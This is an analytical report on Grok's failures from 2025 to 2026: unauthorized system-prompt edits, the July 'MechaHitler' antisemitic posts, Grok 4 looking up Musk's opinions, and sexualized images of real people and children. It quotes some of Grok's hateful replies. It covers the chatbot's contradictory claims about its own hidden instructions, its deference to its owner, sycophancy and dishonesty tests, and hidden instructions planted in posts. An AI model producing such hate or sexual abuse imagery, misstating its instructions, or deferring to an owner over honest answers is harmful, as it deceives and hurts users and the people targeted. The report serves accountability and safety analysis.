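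This continued for hours. By the afternoon it had stopped, and most of the replies had disappeared from X, according to a magazine report archived in the AI Incident Database. xAI said nothing for more than a day, then announced late on May 15 that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change violated its policies and "core values" and had circumvented its review of prompt changes. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement in full.

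xAI did not publish the wording of the edit. The version that circulated came from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, shared a conversation in which Grok produced what it called its instructions. They told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated".

That text is weak evidence, although it would explain the replies well. A language model that is asked for hidden instructions can produce plausible but false ones. Grok could also draw on what people were posting about its malfunction, and Futurism noted that it cited users' posts and media reports as evidence of tampering. Its other statements contradict each other. In one post it wrote that it had instructions to accept white genocide as real, but when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the idea, it answered no, according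 to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After xAI's announcement, Grok attributed the change to "some rogue employee", which added nothing to what the company had already said. xAI has not publicly confirmed the text that Tufekci shared, whereas in February Babuschkin confirmed the line that Grok had printed.

There is better evidence that the fault was in the prompt. xAI said so, and two computer scientists had already told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot very quickly, with no regard for side effects, would edit its prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts this with a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made a version of Claude fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge by finding and amplifying the parts of the model that represented it. Anyone with access to a prompt can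 change it by typing.

In a reply on May 15, Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews and suggested the number might have been manipulated for political reasons. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the same unauthorized edit, since the text Tufekci shared included an instruction to be skeptical of "mainstream narratives". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI blamed that edit. But Grok had stopped bringing up South Africa the previous afternoon, so either xAI had not removed all of the edit by then, or something else caused the reply.

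### Why tests of the model could not catch the edits

Offline evaluations and red teaming before the release of Grok 3 could not have covered the new prompt wording, because it did not exist yet. Even if xAI had given Grok a thousand posts about baseball on May 13 and correctly found no mention of South Africa, the prompt edit would have made that result obsolete by 3:15 the next morning, though the trained model itself was presumably unchanged. The new prompt also took effect at once, which left no later stage for a tester to notice the change.

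Testing the model and its prompt together whenever someone edits the prompt could have caught the problem in May. For example, an automatic test could send Grok 50 posts on everyday subjects and flag any reply that mentions South Africa or another political topic. If the edited prompt caused such replies to only 5% of posts, the test would have about an 8% chance of missing the problem (0.95^50). At 20%, the chance would be about 1 in 70,000. These rates are hypothetical, but so many people saw the replies within hours that the real rate was probably not tiny.

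The same test would have missed the February edit, which had no effect on answers about baseball. To catch it, xAI would have needed a question about Musk and misinformation, and someone to decide which sources a good answer should include. A human reader is the better check in this case, because anyone who understood the edit could see that it protected the company's owner.

Even a good test only works if no one can skip it. According to xAI, the May edit bypassed the company's existing review, so it would have bypassed a test in the same process too.

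### What change control would require

Change control for a system prompt has five main parts:

1. The author of an edit cannot also approve it.
2. Software records the wording, author, approver and time of each edit.
3. The edit must pass an automatic test before it goes live.
4. The new prompt goes to a small share of users first.
5. Staff can restore the old prompt quickly.

They would have affected the two edits differently:

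| Safeguard | February edit | May edit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approver | Very likely stops it | Very likely stops it, if the approver sees the real wording |
| Record of each edit | Identifies the author but stops nothing | The same |
| Automatic test | Stops it only with questions about Musk or Trump | Very likely stops it |
| Staged rollout | Probably no help, because the effect is hard to see | Limits it to a few users, if someone is watching |
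| Quick way back | xAI had one and used it after users complained | xAI restored the old prompt, but only after hours of bad replies |

Requiring a second person to approve each prompt change is the only safeguard that would probably have stopped both edits before they affected any user. Approval would add little delay to the urgent repairs xAI made through the prompt, such as the one to the death penalty answers, because a colleague on call can read one sentence in a minute. A true emergency might justify an edit by one person, with a review the next morning. Nothing publicly known about May 14 suggests that Grok urgently needed new instructions about South Africa.

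The approval also has to be enforced technically, not just by custom. xAI did not explain how its review was circumvented. Whoever made the change may have been able to edit the live prompt directly or approve the edit alone, either of which would call for tighter permissions. A colleague may have approved the edit without reading it, which would call for more careful reviewers. Or someone senior may have told staff to skip the review, in which case neither fix would help much.

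The May failure is not clearly an ownership gap. If xAI's account is right, reviewers were responsible for checking prompt changes and could presumably have rejected this one, but they never got to review it. The February failure is closer to an ownership gap, because it's uncertain whether anyone had to check that edit.

### xAI's three remedies

In its May statement, xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website that records every edit, so that the public could comment on each change. It would add "checks and measures" to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock and respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

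The second promise addresses the cause most directly but is also the vaguest. xAI did not say who would review edits, whether the software would block unapproved edits, or whether the rule applied to executives.

A monitoring team would have helped in May, when the bad replies began in the middle of the night in California. Platformer called the team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, "assuming xAI actually follows through". But such a team can respond only after users have received bad answers. It would also have struggled to detect the February edit, since a reply that leaves out some sources looks normal. xAI did not promise a staged rollout or a test for each new prompt, the two safeguards that could have limited the May failure even if a reviewer had made a mistake.

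xAI published more of its system prompts than most competitors. By November 2025, its public collection included prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The institute found that Google, OpenAI and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic published the prompts for Claude's website and apps, though Simon Willison reported that they omitted the descriptions of Claude's tools.

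### What a published prompt can show

A public prompt lets outsiders read the company's standing instructions without extracting them from the chatbot, and compare them with any instructions the chatbot prints. If Grok printed an instruction about South Africa that was missing from GitHub, either Grok had made it up or xAI had not published everything, and reporters could ask which.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Make The Prompt Public* that publishing system prompts prevents the quickest and crudest abuses, because a company could not add a biased line without everyone knowing. That is true only if the published text is the text that Grok receives. A person who bypasses review to change the prompt is unlikely to upload the edit to GitHub. xAI would have to link deployment to publication so that no prompt could go live without appearing in public. In July 2025, it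 was still copying prompts to GitHub by hand. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that month was missing from the published history.

Even an accurate copy of the prompt would not show everything that shapes a model's behavior. A company can also steer a model through post-training, which the AI Futures Project considered the more likely route for a patient and subtle manipulator. Instructions can also reach a model through a connected tool. Some people suspected that this had happened in May, in which case the main prompt might have shown no sign of it.

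Something like this may already have happened with the February topic. In April 2025, The Decoder asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok no longer named Musk and Trump, and said the answer was hard to determine. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or some other adjustment, though new search results might also explain part of the difference. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about these other methods.

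Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda, proposed in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that companies also disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to news or an executive's decision, and that they keep audit trails. She worried that xAI's publication of its prompts might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. A public prompt shows the instruction but not who asked for it. Only an internal record can show that, and xAI has not released one for either edit.

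### One employee or the company

The person who made the May change is still publicly unknown. xAI has not given a name or job title, or said whether the person had permission to edit prompts, acted on a request or faced discipline. In February, Babuschkin at least described the employee and denied that Musk was involved, but the May statement does not mention Musk.

The simplest reading is that one employee acted alone each time. xAI reversed both edits and called them contrary to its values. Grok also often contradicted Musk on subjects such as immigration, which would be strange if managers closely controlled its politics. The May edit was crude, which fits a lone editor who never tested it. The motive could even have been hostile, since a chatbot that ranted about Musk's favorite subjects would embarrass him. VentureBeat listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest and a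 failed experiment as possibilities, and nothing published since rules any of them out.

The other reading is that the company's leadership or culture invited the edits. The February line protected Musk from criticism. The May replies matched one of the main preoccupations of Musk, who was born in South Africa and has often promoted claims that white people there are under attack. The day before Grok's replies changed, he shared a post about South Africa that contained misinformation, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. That same week, the Trump administration admitted a group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, presumed that Musk had kept trying to bend Grok to his will.

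Musk would not have needed to order the February change. Mowshowitz suggested that the employee understood xAI's culture well and did what the boss seemed to want. He also thought it possible that a leader had demanded an immediate fix when no good one existed. Even if Babuschkin's story was true, he argued, xAI was letting new employees who did not yet understand the company change the prompt on their own. There is some evidence that xAI gave its staff political instructions. DeepLearning.AI's article cites internal documents, reviewed by Business Insider, with instructions for xAI's data labelers to mark examples of "woke ideology".

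An overeager employee is the most likely explanation for the February change. It fits Babuschkin's account and explains why the employee thought the line "would help" in a week when Grok's answers about Musk were embarrassing. The same explanation is plausible for May but has much less support, because nobody outside xAI knows whether the editor was a new engineer or a senior executive. The edit served Musk's interests, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that he knew about it. He could have ordered an edit openly, but that doesn't clear him, because an order from him to skip the review would also have circumvented it.

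A required approval would stop an engineer who guesses wrongly at what Musk wants, but if Musk requested the change, the reviewer would have to refuse the person who controls the company. Of xAI's three promises, publishing the prompts is most likely to restrain an owner, because it shows changes to people who do not work for him, but it would have to be automatic.

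## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok praised Hitler on X less than two months after xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. xAI blamed one of its own software updates, rather than an unauthorized edit as it had before.

### From Musk's announcement to the pause

Musk had complained about Grok's politics for weeks. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had recently been more common than left-wing violence, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. According to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that secondhand smoke isn't real.

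On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The next day, a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films. Grok answered yes and cited "Jewish executives". That weekend it also wrote that cuts by Musk and Trump had contributed to deaths in the Texas floods, so its answers did not simply match its owner's opinions.

On Sunday evening, xAI added several lines to the prompt it published on GitHub. They included instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided those claims were well substantiated, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025).

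The worst posts followed another update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7. On Tuesday, Grok identified someone in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the floods. According to CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*, it added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". The phrase alludes to an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok chose Hitler and then recommended camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein 3D.

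xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday, about 16 hours after the update. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content because it had insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians. On July 12, xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and explained what it thought had happened, as Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

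### How old instructions reached the model

xAI's technical account, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* (2025) reproduces, places the fault "upstream" of the bot, in software that runs before the model writes anything. That software still contained some "deprecated" instructions, meaning that xAI's programmers had marked them as outdated. The July 7 update accidentally added eleven of them to what Grok received. The failure would then have happened roughly like this:

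1. A user tags Grok in a thread on X, and the bot's software collects the posts for the model to read.
2. The updated code adds the eleven old instructions.
3. The model reads a hateful thread together with instructions to match its tone and be engaging. It writes a reply in the same spirit instead of refusing.
4. That reply becomes part of the thread, so the next question reaches the model with Grok's own hateful post attached.

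The last step helps explain why the posts escalated. In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz described a similar loop, in which a model that has started to write like an extremist predicts what an extremist would write next.

To find the cause, xAI ran "ablations", removing parts of Grok's instructions to see whether the bad replies stopped, and blamed three lines. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already said. The instruction not to repeat the post may matter more than it seems, because a reply that has to match a hateful post without repeating it can easily become more extreme.

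xAI did not publish the results of these experiments, so outsiders can't tell how often each line produced a hateful answer. Its account also leaves a puzzle. If the instructions were old, Grok had presumably followed them at some point without calling itself MechaHitler. One possible answer comes from Wyatt Walls, the X user who exposed the February edit. Mowshowitz quoted Walls as saying that xAI had made a much larger prompt change two days earlier, which removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. The old instructions may have been fairly harmless while those warnings were in place. That would make the failure similar to OpenAI's, in which changes that looked fine separately did damage together.

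### What readers of the public prompt could see

The lines on GitHub and the lines that xAI later blamed have a similar political flavor, but they are different instructions:

| Subject | Added to the public prompt on July 6 | Added by the July 7 update |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive claims | Allowed if well substantiated | Grok is "not afraid to offend", with no mention of evidence |
| News media | Assume their subjective viewpoints are biased | Do not "blindly defer" to mainstream authority or media |
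| Sources | Look for ones that represent all sides | Give no links or citations in the reply |
| Tone | Nothing similar in the lines The Verge quoted | Match the post and reply like a human |

A careful reader could have seen on Sunday that xAI was pushing Grok to the right and loosening its restraints, and some did. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that by Tuesday morning users were complaining about the new instructions and about an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental". The missing warnings about X posts were an even better reason to worry.

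xAI considered the instruction to reflect the tone of the post the most important one. If that instruction reached Grok only through the faulty code, anyone reading the prompts on GitHub could not have seen it. They also could not have seen the line about offending people, which Willison found was missing there. The Verge had noted on July 7 that xAI might have made other changes that weren't public.

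The public "politically incorrect" instruction also misled people about the cause. xAI deleted it after the posts, and many observers took the deletion as a sign that the instruction had caused them. Much of the early debate was therefore about whether one fairly mild sentence could have produced praise for Hitler.

### The competing explanations

On July 9 Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too "eager to please". He later blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was ‘manipulated’ into praising Hitler*. On July 12 xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model. The same day, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI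 apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces his post.

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full ‘MechaHitler?’* that new training was a more likely cause of Grok's posts than a system prompt. If a single line had been all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, Messing said, that would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". The programmer Sean Goedecke agreed. His *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard to give LLMs the right personality* compares the case to an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it also began to praise Nazis. Training a model to be somewhat more right-wing might likewise move it much further than anyone intended.

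Each explanation makes a different group responsible:

| Explanation | Layer at fault | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions (xAI) | Joining code and prompt | Engineers who run the bot on X |
| Too much compliance (Musk, July 9) | Post-training or prompt | Post-training researchers, or whoever maintains the prompt |
| "Garbage" in the foundation model (Musk, July 12) | Pre-training | The team that selects the data |
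| A push to the right in training (critics) | Post-training | Post-training researchers, and whoever set the political goal |

xAI's account best explains the timing. The posts became far worse within hours of the update. According to Mowshowitz, reports at the time also indicated that the private version of Grok, which people use outside public threads, was behaving normally. If both versions used the same model, a fault in the model alone should have affected both.

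Messing, Goedecke and Mowshowitz all doubted that a prompt could have caused the posts, but they wrote before xAI revealed the eleven extra instructions. Mowshowitz was confident that the publicly known line of the prompt would not have affected ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini this way. He was probably right, but the extra instructions included an order to match the tone of the thread, which is a much stronger push toward hateful posts when the thread itself is hateful.

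Grok's compliance with users also explains some of the posts. The name "MechaHitler" seems to have come from users who pressed Grok to choose between loaded names, and Mowshowitz thought it only "a bit of a stretch" to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler. He also warned that posts can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received.

Compliance explains the Steinberg reply less well. eWeek, citing NBC, reported that the person in the screenshot was not Cindy Steinberg, so Grok apparently supplied the Jewish surname and then mocked it. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* adds that Grok went on to mention Steinberg in other posts without being asked. The old prompt included an instruction that Grok "must mention" any news related to a post. This may explain some of the unrequested mentions, although xAI did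 not list it among the instructions it blamed.

xAI's account does not explain what Grok wrote before the July 7 update, including its reply about Jewish executives two days earlier. *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (Axios, 2025) quoted Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who pointed out that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new. Something in the model or an earlier prompt already made such answers possible. xAI has not said what changed in Musk's "improved" version of July 4, and Walls thought Musk's posts suggested that xAI had been retraining Grok.

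Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* suggested another cause, that Grok was trying to be like Musk. That same week, Grok answered a question about Musk and Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. Walls suspected from this that xAI had quietly put its next model, Grok 4, on X before the official launch. If so, the normal behavior of the private version would reveal little about the model behind the public one. But the evidence for an early launch is weak, and a model told to reply "just like a human" might adopt an odd identity anyway.

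Most likely, the July 7 update triggered the failure and Grok's training did little to prevent it. xAI's own experiments support both conclusions. If three sentences about tone and political correctness were enough to make Grok recommend camps, its post-training had not taught it strongly enough to refuse. Musk's complaint about the foundation model may be partly right for the same reason, although other large models are also trained on data that includes extremist text.

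This makes the engineers who released the update responsible for the immediate cause and the post-training staff responsible for a weakness it exposed. Musk's responsibility is harder to assess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that Musk had neither intended this result nor benefited from it, and Mowshowitz agreed. That seems right, since X switched Grok off the same day. But Musk had publicly demanded a less "woke" chatbot, and xAI's staff were quickly changing Grok's instructions to make it one. The New York Times tested Grok and found that by July 11, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Even the outdated instructions called Grok "maximally based", slang for being unashamed of unpopular opinions, so somebody at xAI had once wanted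 it to sound that way.

### Why the May safeguards did not help

xAI's promise to review prompt changes should have been the most useful of the three it made in May. But engineers can also change the prompt a model receives by changing the code that assembles it. If the July 7 update merely reactivated old code, a reviewer might have seen a few lines of software and none of the eleven instructions, and a rule that covers only edits to the prompt file would not have applied. To catch such changes, reviewers would have to read the complete text that the model receives after all the code has run.

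Publishing the prompts failed for a related reason. xAI published a file, while the model received that file plus whatever the software added.

The round-the-clock monitoring team that xAI had promised had the best chance of stopping the posts. According to a letter that 16 members of Congress sent to Musk, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. A simple program that counted repeated phrases could have raised an alarm. xAI says it saw the replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating at once, but it left Grok running until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. Either nobody on the team recognized the problem overnight, or the people who did could not switch Grok off.

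xAI also seems to have had no effective filter on what Grok posted. Its first statement, on the evening of July 8, said it had now "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Messing said that he would have used a program to detect hate speech in the first place. Such a filter would have blocked many of the posts whatever their cause. Specialists in online abuse would probably also have recognized "every damn time" early, but NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself ‘MechaHitler’* (2025) recalls that Musk had eliminated much of the platform's trust and safety staff after buying it.

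xAI said on July 12 that its staff connect each new model to the bot, then test and red-team the whole system, including its prompt, against the range of "personas on X". In such a test, someone posing as an ordinary troll would probably have found the July 7 fault within ten minutes. xAI does not say whether anyone ran this test on the update. It describes the test as a step for new versions of the model, so a code change may not have required it. After the failure, xAI deleted the instructions, replayed the threads that had caused the bad replies and added unspecified "pre-release processes", which suggests that the old process had a gap.

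In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), the members of Congress asked which checks xAI had added since May, whether the July update had followed a different process, and whether any test had shown signs of antisemitism before the release. The answer to the last question would show whether somebody overruled or ignored a warning, or whether a test was missing or skipped. xAI's public account doesn't settle this, and it doesn't name any person or team.

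In a post on July 12, Musk said he had spent hours working on the system prompt himself. He may only have been experimenting, and the post is not evidence that he changed the live version. But a rule requiring review of prompt changes is harder to enforce when one of the people writing prompts owns the company.

### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 late on July 9, about a day after it had switched the bot off. It had planned the launch before the Hitler posts and went ahead with it. On a livestream, Musk called the new model "the smartest AI in the world".

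xAI published no system card for Grok 4, though its competitors usually release one with a major model. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) noted that xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and reasonably wondered whether xAI had done the tests properly.

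Even a full set of those results might not have covered antisemitism, because tests of dangerous capabilities usually measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February, covered malicious use and loss of control, and applied only to models not yet in development. xAI had planned to update the draft within three months but took six, and the *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated August 20, well after the launch.

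Users soon found two new faults in Grok 4. One appeared when they asked for its surname. Grok had none, so it searched the internet, found the meme from the previous week, and answered "MechaHitler". Goedecke had warned that a model that searches for itself online would "get told that it's a Nazi". Tests done before July 8 could not have caught this fault, because the meme did not yet exist.

Testers could have found the other fault more easily. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a contested subject, such as the war between Israel and the Palestinians or the New York mayoral election, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that xAI had built it, so it looked for what the company or Musk thought. Nobody outside xAI found an instruction to do this. Read thought there was better evidence that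 the habit had emerged in training than that someone had ordered it. Ordinary users could see the searches, so a short list of political questions would very likely have exposed the habit before launch.

By July 15, xAI had added prompt lines against both faults. Willison (2025) showed from the GitHub record that in one line xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI published these edits as it had promised in May, and anyone could read the new wording within days. But the prompt change was only a stopgap for the Musk searches, and xAI wrote in a note beside the published prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

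## What xAI changed after July 2025 and whether it worked

Six weeks after xAI switched off Grok for praising Hitler, the company replaced its draft safety policy with a finished *Risk Management Framework*. The framework describes "designating risk owners", who are responsible for reducing the risks xAI has identified. It does not name them, give their job titles or specify whether they can delay a release.

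### What the framework measures

xAI wrote the framework mainly with catastrophes in mind. It concentrates on misuse that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and on the risk of people losing control of an AI system. It sets no rules about hate speech, political slant or sexual images. It does cover dishonesty and sycophancy, because xAI thinks they could make a loss of control more likely.

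xAI set two numerical limits for releasing a system. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI also measures sycophancy but set no limit for it.

Both limits are loose. A system that answered 4% of the restricted questions would pass, but someone who tried 20 of them would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96^20), if the attempts were independent. xAI also wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh a risk found by a benchmark, so it may release a model that fails a test.

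xAI claimed in the same document that its models did not show high levels of "concerning propensities", such as deception and sycophancy, in real-world use. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's explanation in July, when he blamed the Hitler posts partly on Grok being too "eager to please".

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks from misaligned AI. The test is more relevant to ordinary model behavior, since users want honest answers, but a model can pass while lying nearly half the time. The post also notes as an improvement that xAI had just published its first model card, since Grok 4 had launched without one.

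xAI has since revised the framework twice:

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of risk owners | Reduce identified risks | Also audit compliance and watch for incidents | Reduce risks and watch for incidents |
| Limit on restricted biology and chemistry answers | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No number |
| Limit on dishonesty | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No number |
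| Sexual images of real people | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In the December version, xAI also made the risk owners responsible for periodic audits, so they may have been checking their own work. The European code described earlier assigns audits to someone else. The June version mentions legal and compliance reviews instead, which is probably better. xAI also now calls its safety evaluations "a precondition for release" and says it will proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. But it gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell which results would be unacceptable.

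### The public prompts

In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of software projects, shows that they were still public a year later.

The collection may not be complete. SourcePulse's summary lists the chat assistant, search summaries and a feature that explains posts, but not the image generator, though the summary itself may be incomplete. There is also no public evidence that xAI has automated the updates, a step Willison urged after the July failure.

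The published prompts proved useful as evidence. When Virginia sued Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images in November 2026, it quoted instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Publication let outsiders read these instructions but gave them no power to reject them.

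### A small safety team loses its leaders

xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to two people who spoke to the Post for The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. OpenAI and other competitors had dozens of people on similar teams. The number may understate the effort at xAI, because the team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons and other employees also worked on Grok's behavior.

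Several of those employees soon left. In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Gold reported three departures in the weeks before the image scandal: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work in post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led post-training for personality and model behavior. Chen, the person most directly responsible for Grok's manner, left less than six months after Grok called itself MechaHitler. Gold did not report why the three left.

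Devin Kim, an engineer, says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes his lawsuit. Kim's complaints were about racial bias and dangerous advice about weapons, not sexual images. His account of the firing is unproven.

In February 2026, xAI also lost Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety. By then, half of the founding team had left (Nolan, 2026, *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company*). Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Former employees gave The Verge a different explanation, which The Decoder summarizes in *xAI’s founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said that many people had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content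 and lack of safety standards. Another said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company."

That last claim is an exaggeration, since xAI had filters for weapons questions and at least a few safety staff. Both former employees were anonymous, and people who leave a company on bad terms may describe it harshly. Still, their account fits the Post's figures. By February, xAI was trying to hire more safety experts, according to The Independent. But it is not publicly known how large the team is now or who took over Ba's responsibility for safety.

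### What the image feature allowed

Grok's image generator, Imagine, was the first big test of these arrangements. It had a "spicy" mode for sexual content, which xAI made free to all users on August 7, 2025. The Consumer Federation of America's *Spicy Grok Request for Investigation* (2025) reports that in a test four days later, Grok did not offer the spicy option for uploaded photographs of real people, but it would make nude videos from pictures it had generated itself. One journalist got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

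In December, xAI gave all users tools to edit images. Someone who saw a photograph of a woman on X could tag Grok, ask it to put her in a bikini, and get the altered picture as a public reply, all without her permission. The limit on real photographs that testers had found in August either did not apply to this feature or did not work.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied more than 20,000 of Grok's images from December 25 to January 1. Of the images of people, 53% showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similarly little clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

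xAI's own acceptable use policy banned both pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children. The company suspended some accounts and removed some images. On January 1, an employee told a worried user that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails.

Better monitoring would not have helped much, because xAI evidently knew what Grok was doing and could have stopped it sooner. The images appeared publicly on X, where xAI said it watched Grok's behavior, and Musk reposted bikini pictures of people including Bill Gates. In July, xAI had switched off Grok's replies about 16 hours after the faulty update. This time, nearly three weeks passed between the start of AI Forensics' sample and xAI's announcement that it had blocked such edits on X.

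### A product decision and a failure of checking

xAI plainly chose to let Grok make sexual content. It marketed the spicy mode, and Musk argued in August 2025 that such a mode had helped earlier technologies, such as VHS, to succeed. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, later told investors that Grok had modes "designed to" produce "less reserved" output, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

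xAI also had a commercial motive. heise online's *Media report* summarizes the Post's finding that Musk had pushed to make Grok more popular after leaving his government job in May 2025. The Independent wrote that he had told engineers to emphasize sexual features that would keep people using Grok, and that by early February it ranked sixth on Apple's US chart of free apps.

It is less clear who decided that Grok could undress real people. One of Gold's sources said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring", and that at a meeting with several teams shortly before the scandal he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine. This is good evidence that Musk wanted fewer limits, but it does not show that he approved this use, and xAI has not said who did.

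Whoever approved it had been warned. Safety teams at X had repeatedly told management that its AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two of the Post's sources. One of Gold's sources said staff had also raised concerns with Musk about inappropriate content. These warnings described what later happened, while those at Google were mostly about a different fault.

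The images of children look more like a failure of checking. There is no evidence that anyone at xAI wanted them, and Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His denial doesn't cover sexualized images of children who were not naked, but it suggests that such images were not the aim. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Gold that a company can scan a photograph for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one. This slows answers, takes more computation and makes the model refuse some harmless requests.

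It is unclear which checks xAI had. One of Gold's sources questioned whether the company still used outside tools from Thorn and Hive to detect abuse images. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond. X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted on X. This part of the failure does resemble an ownership gap, because the people who knew most about abuse on the platform had little or no control over the program producing it.

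A scanner and a test with ordinary photographs could have caught many of the pictures of children, but xAI would still have had to decide whether Grok should undress adults without their consent. If Musk wanted to loosen a limit on that, xAI's safety staff could warn him, as X's staff apparently did, but he could ignore them. Only someone he could not overrule, such as a regulator or a court, could have enforced the limit.

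### The restrictions

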